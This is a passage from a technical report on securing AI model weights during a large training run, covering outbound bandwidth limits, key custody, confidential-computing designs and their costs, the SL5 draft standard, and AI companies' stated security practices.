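Engineers need to follow the run's progress, so some information still has to leave in readable form. Suppose the gate program releases 100 four-byte numbers per step, or about 33 bytes a second. Malicious training code could disguise other data as these numbers, but sending the 16-bit weights this way would take about 1,900 years. If the code could reach the data keys, however, it could send all 1,024 keys for a checkpoint in about 16 minutes. Keeping those keys away from the training code therefore matters as much as limiting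 the code's output.

### Limiting what can leave the building

An outbound bandwidth limit works even when the owner doesn't know which program is malicious. At 1 MB/s, sending 2 TB takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The table compares several limits. Its third column assumes that the thief first rounds the weights to 4 bits each, which shrinks them to 0.5 TB but makes the model somewhat worse.

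| Total outbound limit | 2 TB of 16-bit weights | 0.5 TB of 4-bit weights | 1,024 data keys (33 KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s | 33 minutes | 8 minutes | Under a second |
| 100 MB/s | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | Under a second |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 6 days | Under a second |
| 3.2 KB/s (RAND's suggested yearly total) | 20 years | 5 years | 10 seconds |

A limit of 1 MB/s gives the owner time to notice a theft, but it doesn't prevent one over a long run. In 90 days, 7.8 TB could leave, which is nearly four copies of the 16-bit weights. Limiting the total for the run to 5% of the weights' size would require an average limit of about 13 KB/s.

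The last column of the table shows how the limit can fail. If the owner keeps encrypted checkpoints at another site and a thief copies them there, the thief only has to get the keys past the limit. These checkpoints therefore need strict protection even though they are encrypted, and the owner should wrap their data keys under a separate key that the training servers can't use.

The limit on outbound data should apply to the whole site, because a thief could otherwise send a little from each of 1,024 servers. It should also be enforced on separate equipment with different administrators, so that someone who controls the training cluster can't raise it. Sending the finished model to customers or another data centre requires an exception, which the quorum can approve for one encrypted copy and one destination.

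Network limits don't stop a person from carrying the data out. A 2 TB solid-state drive can be about the size of a stick of gum. Guards, searches and disabled USB ports address that risk. Physical security is also the main defence against interposers until processors encrypt memory differently.

Fitting an interposer normally means switching a server off and opening it. Monitoring would detect the missing server, but with a hardware failure every three hours, one more might not stand out. The owner could require two people to open any server, record the work on camera and inspect the memory slots before the server receives another key. These rules make an attack by a lone technician much harder, but they don't protect against two technicians working together or an interposer fitted before delivery.

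## Total cost of three custody designs

Three designs cover the main ways to combine the protections described so far. All three keep the root key in an HSM, but they differ in what protects the weights after the HSM unwraps a data key.

- **Design A** encrypts checkpoints with keys that the HSM wraps, and the network cards encrypt traffic between servers. It has no TEEs, so anyone who controls a server's host software can read the weights there.
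- **Design B** adds a TEE to every server, and the key service releases data keys only to machines that pass attestation. Gradients travel between servers through the CPUs.
- **Design C** is Design B with direct links that encrypt in hardware, both between GPUs and between servers.

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* lists what a system like Design B needs: a measured confidential virtual machine, a CPU and GPU in confidential mode, an attestation verifier, a key service, and logs that record events without exposing the data.

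### A formula for effective training time

The effective time per step, *E*, includes the time that the cluster loses to checkpoints and failures:

*E* = *S* + *G* + *N* + [*D* + (τ/*M*)(*R* + τ/2)] / *k*

- *S* is the ordinary step time, 12 seconds.
- *G* is the time that encrypted NVLink and slower kernel launches add.
- *N* is the extra network time that computation doesn't hide.
- *D* is how long each checkpoint stops training.
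- τ is the time between checkpoints (30 minutes), and *M* is the time between failures (three hours).
- *R* is the time a restart takes. Each failure also wastes τ/2 of work on average.
- *k* is the number of steps between checkpoints, which is 150 for 12-second steps and fewer for longer ones.

Suppose that, without any protection, checkpoints save entirely in the background and a restart takes ten minutes, as it did in Meta's large runs before Meta changed its recovery method. The expected loss per interval is then one sixth of 25 minutes, or 250 seconds. Spread over 150 steps, this adds 1.7 seconds to each step, for an effective step time of 13.7 seconds.

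Each range below runs from the low case to the high case.

| Input | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G*, NVLink and launches | 0 | 1.6 s (measured) to 3.2 s (measured) | 0.24 s (vendor claim) to 3.2 s (measured on Blackwell) |
| *N*, exposed network time | 0 to 0.06 s (estimated) | 0.3 to 8.2 s (estimated) | 0 to 0.6 s (estimated) |
| *D*, pause per checkpoint | 0 to 1 s (estimated) | 0 to 1.5 s (estimated) | 0 to 1.5 s (estimated) |
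| Addition to *R* | 2 s (estimated) | 20 s to 5 min (estimated) | 20 s to 5 min (estimated) |

The measured values for *G* come from applying the 13% and 27% slowdowns on single Blackwell servers to a 12-second step. They already include the delay from slow kernel launches. The vendor claim is NVIDIA's "up to 98%" of normal speed, which comes from inference tests.

For Design B, *N* depends on how fast each GPU can copy data through the CPU, which ranges from 34 GB/s down to 3.5 GB/s. Design A's high case assumes that encryption in the cards slows the network by 10%, which is probably too pessimistic. Design C's high case doubles the ordinary network time, in case traffic still has to pass through the processor.

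Designs B and C have a longer restart to allow for model loading, which took 287 seconds on one confidential server before engineers optimised it.

| Design and case | Step with *G* and *N* | Effective step | Increase | Extra GPUs' worth of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.0 s | 13.7 s | – | – |
| A, low | 12.0 s | 13.7 s | Under 0.1% | About 1 |
| A, high | 12.1 s | 13.7 s | 0.6% | 50 |
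| B, low | 13.9 s | 15.9 s | 16% | 1,300 |
| B, high | 23.4 s | 27.3 s | 100% | 8,200 |
| C, low | 12.2 s | 14.0 s | 2% | 180 |
| C, high | 15.8 s | 18.4 s | 35% | 2,900 |

The last column multiplies the increase by the run's 8,192 GPUs. A 13% longer step, for example, uses as much extra GPU time as adding about 1,065 GPUs. The percentages hardly depend on the assumed restart time. If an ordinary restart took 31 minutes instead of 10, the increase in Design B's low case would still be 16%.

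Design A adds so little overhead that other settings have a larger effect on training time. For example, saving checkpoints every 13 minutes instead of every 30 would shorten the effective step by about 4%, as long as the saves still ran in the background.

For Design B, a reasonable planning case assumes both the 13% NVLink penalty and copying at 10 GB/s. Together they raise the effective step time by 34% to 18.4 seconds, which adds about 2,800 GPUs' worth of time. More than half of the added time comes from the network detour, so an owner who wants to reduce Design B's overhead should start with the detour.

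Buying 2,800 more GPUs wouldn't fully make up for the loss. They would hold about 22 more copies of the model, and if the batch stayed at 10 million tokens, each copy would process about 28 sequences per step instead of 38. With the simplest pipeline schedule, GPUs would then be idle 35% of the time instead of 28%. The larger cluster would also have more frequent GPU failures. The owner could instead let a 90-day run take 121 days. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the extra 31 days would cost about $18 million, compared with at most $0.3 million for Design A.

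### Engineering costs

The formula leaves out debugging time. If the whole cluster sits idle for a day while engineers look for a fault, the run loses 1.1% of its 90 days, about twice Design A's highest overhead. Three such days would exceed the overhead in Design C's low case. Designs B and C make these delays more likely because engineers can't rely on GPU profilers or log in to a stalled server.

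The team would also have to change its training software by replacing kernels that rely on multicast, removing pinned memory where it has become slow, and retuning its gradient buckets. Design B also needs software that passes gradients through the CPUs efficiently, which no one has publicly tested on a large cluster. The team can reuse most of this work in later runs, but it pays for the extra GPU time in every run.

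Attestation also needs specialist staff. VentureBeat reported on a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestation and 75% had a skills shortage. Only 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production.

### Which attackers each design stops

| Attacker | Design A | Designs B and C |
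|---|---|---|
| Outsider who copies stored checkpoints | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider who takes over the host's software | No | Yes, unless the TEE has a flaw |
| Outsider who takes over the training program | No | No |
| Insider with administrator rights on the host | No | Yes, unless the insider gets malicious code approved |
| Cloud operator using only software | No | Mostly |
| Thief who removes a drive | Yes | Yes |
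| Someone who taps cables between servers | Yes | Yes |
| Technician who fits a probe inside a server | No | Not reliably |
| Leading state making a top-priority effort | No | No |

Design A suits an owner who runs its own building and trusts its administrators. Design B is for an owner who rents servers or wants protection from its own host administrators.

Design C stops the same attackers as Design B, so its advantage is speed, but it requires the owner to trust the firmware in thousands of network cards, which handle only encrypted data in Design B.

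### What an owner can buy in late 2026

An owner can buy everything in Design A today. The parts for Design B are also on sale, but the owner would have to connect more than a thousand servers without a public example to follow.

Design C is only partly available. Neither NVIDIA nor an independent tester has shown confidential GPUs in different racks exchanging data directly through their network cards.

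A compromise might be available sooner. If each 72-GPU rack adds up its own gradients first, the CPU detour adds almost no time. With the 13% NVLink penalty, effective step time would then increase by about 14%, much less than in Design B's planning case. This relies on the rack's confidential mode working for training, which NVIDIA hasn't demonstrated publicly.

### What the SL5 draft standard requires

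RAND's highest security level, SL5, requires more than any of the three designs provides. In March 2026, the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads published a first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare. Its goal is for AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It addresses attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

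The draft's requirements for accelerators show where Designs B and C fall short:

- The accelerator itself must block the host from its memory, and the host must be unable to override this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the CPU.
- Data must arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator. In Designs B and C, the virtual machine on the CPU decrypts the checkpoints first.
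- The chip must resist tampering wherever it holds readable data, and might erase that data if it detects an attack. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from the protection it promises.
- The accelerator must check a signature on all the code it runs, including each small operation that makes up a training step.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to meet the second requirement during inference. The accelerator sends its own attestation to the key service and receives a key that is never exposed to the CPU, so the CPU only forwards encrypted data. With this approach, the illustrative run would need a data key for each GPU's share of a checkpoint. A fast HSM could keep up with that, but the GPUs would need built-in support for encrypting their own checkpoints.

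Signatures alone don't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks. A compromised host could steal the weights by running one approved operation that copies them into a buffer, then another that sends the buffer's contents out of the GPU. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, the owner could combine operations into larger kernels and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in sequence. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both methods for training as an open question.

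The draft requires each accelerator to have a secure element, a small protected store that the host can't reach. Two people must approve operations that involve weights or the keys protecting them, and at least one must come from the most strictly vetted group of staff. The run would still need an HSM so that replacement servers can load old checkpoints, and a quorum on that HSM fits well with the two-person rule.

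The network rules are stricter still. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in a "Weight Enclave", which must be in a single building and have no direct network connection to another enclave. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave the enclave. The wider SL5 network has no outside connections, but it can link several sites through pairs of encryptors from different suppliers. Each encryptor needs validation at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher.

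The illustrative run could fit in one enclave, but splitting it between two sites would be very hard. Any data above the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted drives. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients on such drives once a day. At full speed, the illustrative run completes 7,200 steps in a day, about 14 times the 500 steps between exchanges in the original DiLoCo tests. No one has shown that a model of this size would still learn well with exchanges this far apart.

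The rules would also slow down engineers. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so the team would have to test and sign every change before running it on the real weights. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights could run elsewhere on the SL5 network with fewer restrictions.

Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will exist in time. Chip makers have to include the necessary features before they finalise a chip's design for manufacturing, so buyers need to ask for them years in advance. The document is a voluntary preliminary draft. The people acknowledged in it include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed doesn't imply that they endorse everything in it.

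### Nevo's proposal for a national programme

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report on securing weights, argues that companies won't pay for this level of security on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on protection. Nevo therefore wants the White House to coordinate a national programme.

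The hardware part would fund research on confidential computing and on clusters that withstand physical and side-channel attacks. It would also help chip makers adopt protections against tampering, including some that the US government has not previously shared. This part is the most relevant to HSM custody because none of the three designs reliably stops a technician from physically probing the hardware.

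The programme would then build small pilot sites, followed by full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centres and run them with private partners, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo says the aim is to have the tools ready, and preparing them needn't slow AI development before anyone decides to use them.

The pilot sites would support inference but not pretraining, the long first stage of training that the illustrative run represents. Supporting only inference would keep the sites small, and they could still protect a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. But they wouldn't test gradient traffic between thousands of GPUs, which accounts for most of Design B's cost in the planning case. The programme would need a separate training test across at least a few racks before anyone committed tens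 of billions of dollars to a full site.

### What AI companies say they do

Anthropic has come closest to discussing confidential computing for training. In February 2026, it listed possible long-term security projects, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing "during the entire lifecycle of model R&D" (*Previous goals*, 2026). Listing this as something to study suggests that Anthropic wasn't already using confidential computing throughout development. By April, it had started two other projects, a small-scale trial of extreme security practices and work on a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

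In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In an October update, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity would fall without outside connections, but hadn't focused on the corresponding physical security. It plans to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon, but hasn't announced a similar plan for training. It also added goals for physical and platform security as it builds more of its own data centres.

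Anthropic's existing protections, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), are closer to conventional security. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and controls on software changes. All three could form part of Design A and would remain useful in Design B.

Whether Design A is enough depends partly on whether the owner trusts its cloud provider. An earlier Anthropic policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers the company should resist. The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If so, Design A fails on any server those companies host.

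OpenAI publicly supported confidential computing in 2024, when its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* listed trusted computing for accelerators first among six security measures that needed more research and investment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the goal was for owners to verify GPUs cryptographically and keep weights encrypted until they load. This would also protect stored weights in a training run, but OpenAI was proposing it for the industry, not describing its own clusters.

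OpenAI described those clusters separately in *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises the main parts as key management services for credentials and other secrets, temporary access for researchers, approval by several people for infrastructure changes, and special controls for unreleased weights. This setup resembles Design A more than Design B, although OpenAI may well have changed its systems since.

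Google, Apple and Meta already run confidential inference in production, according to the online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Those systems mainly protect users' questions from the company that hosts the model. Nevo notes that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework planned only SL2, which doesn't cover insiders or organised cybercrime, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.
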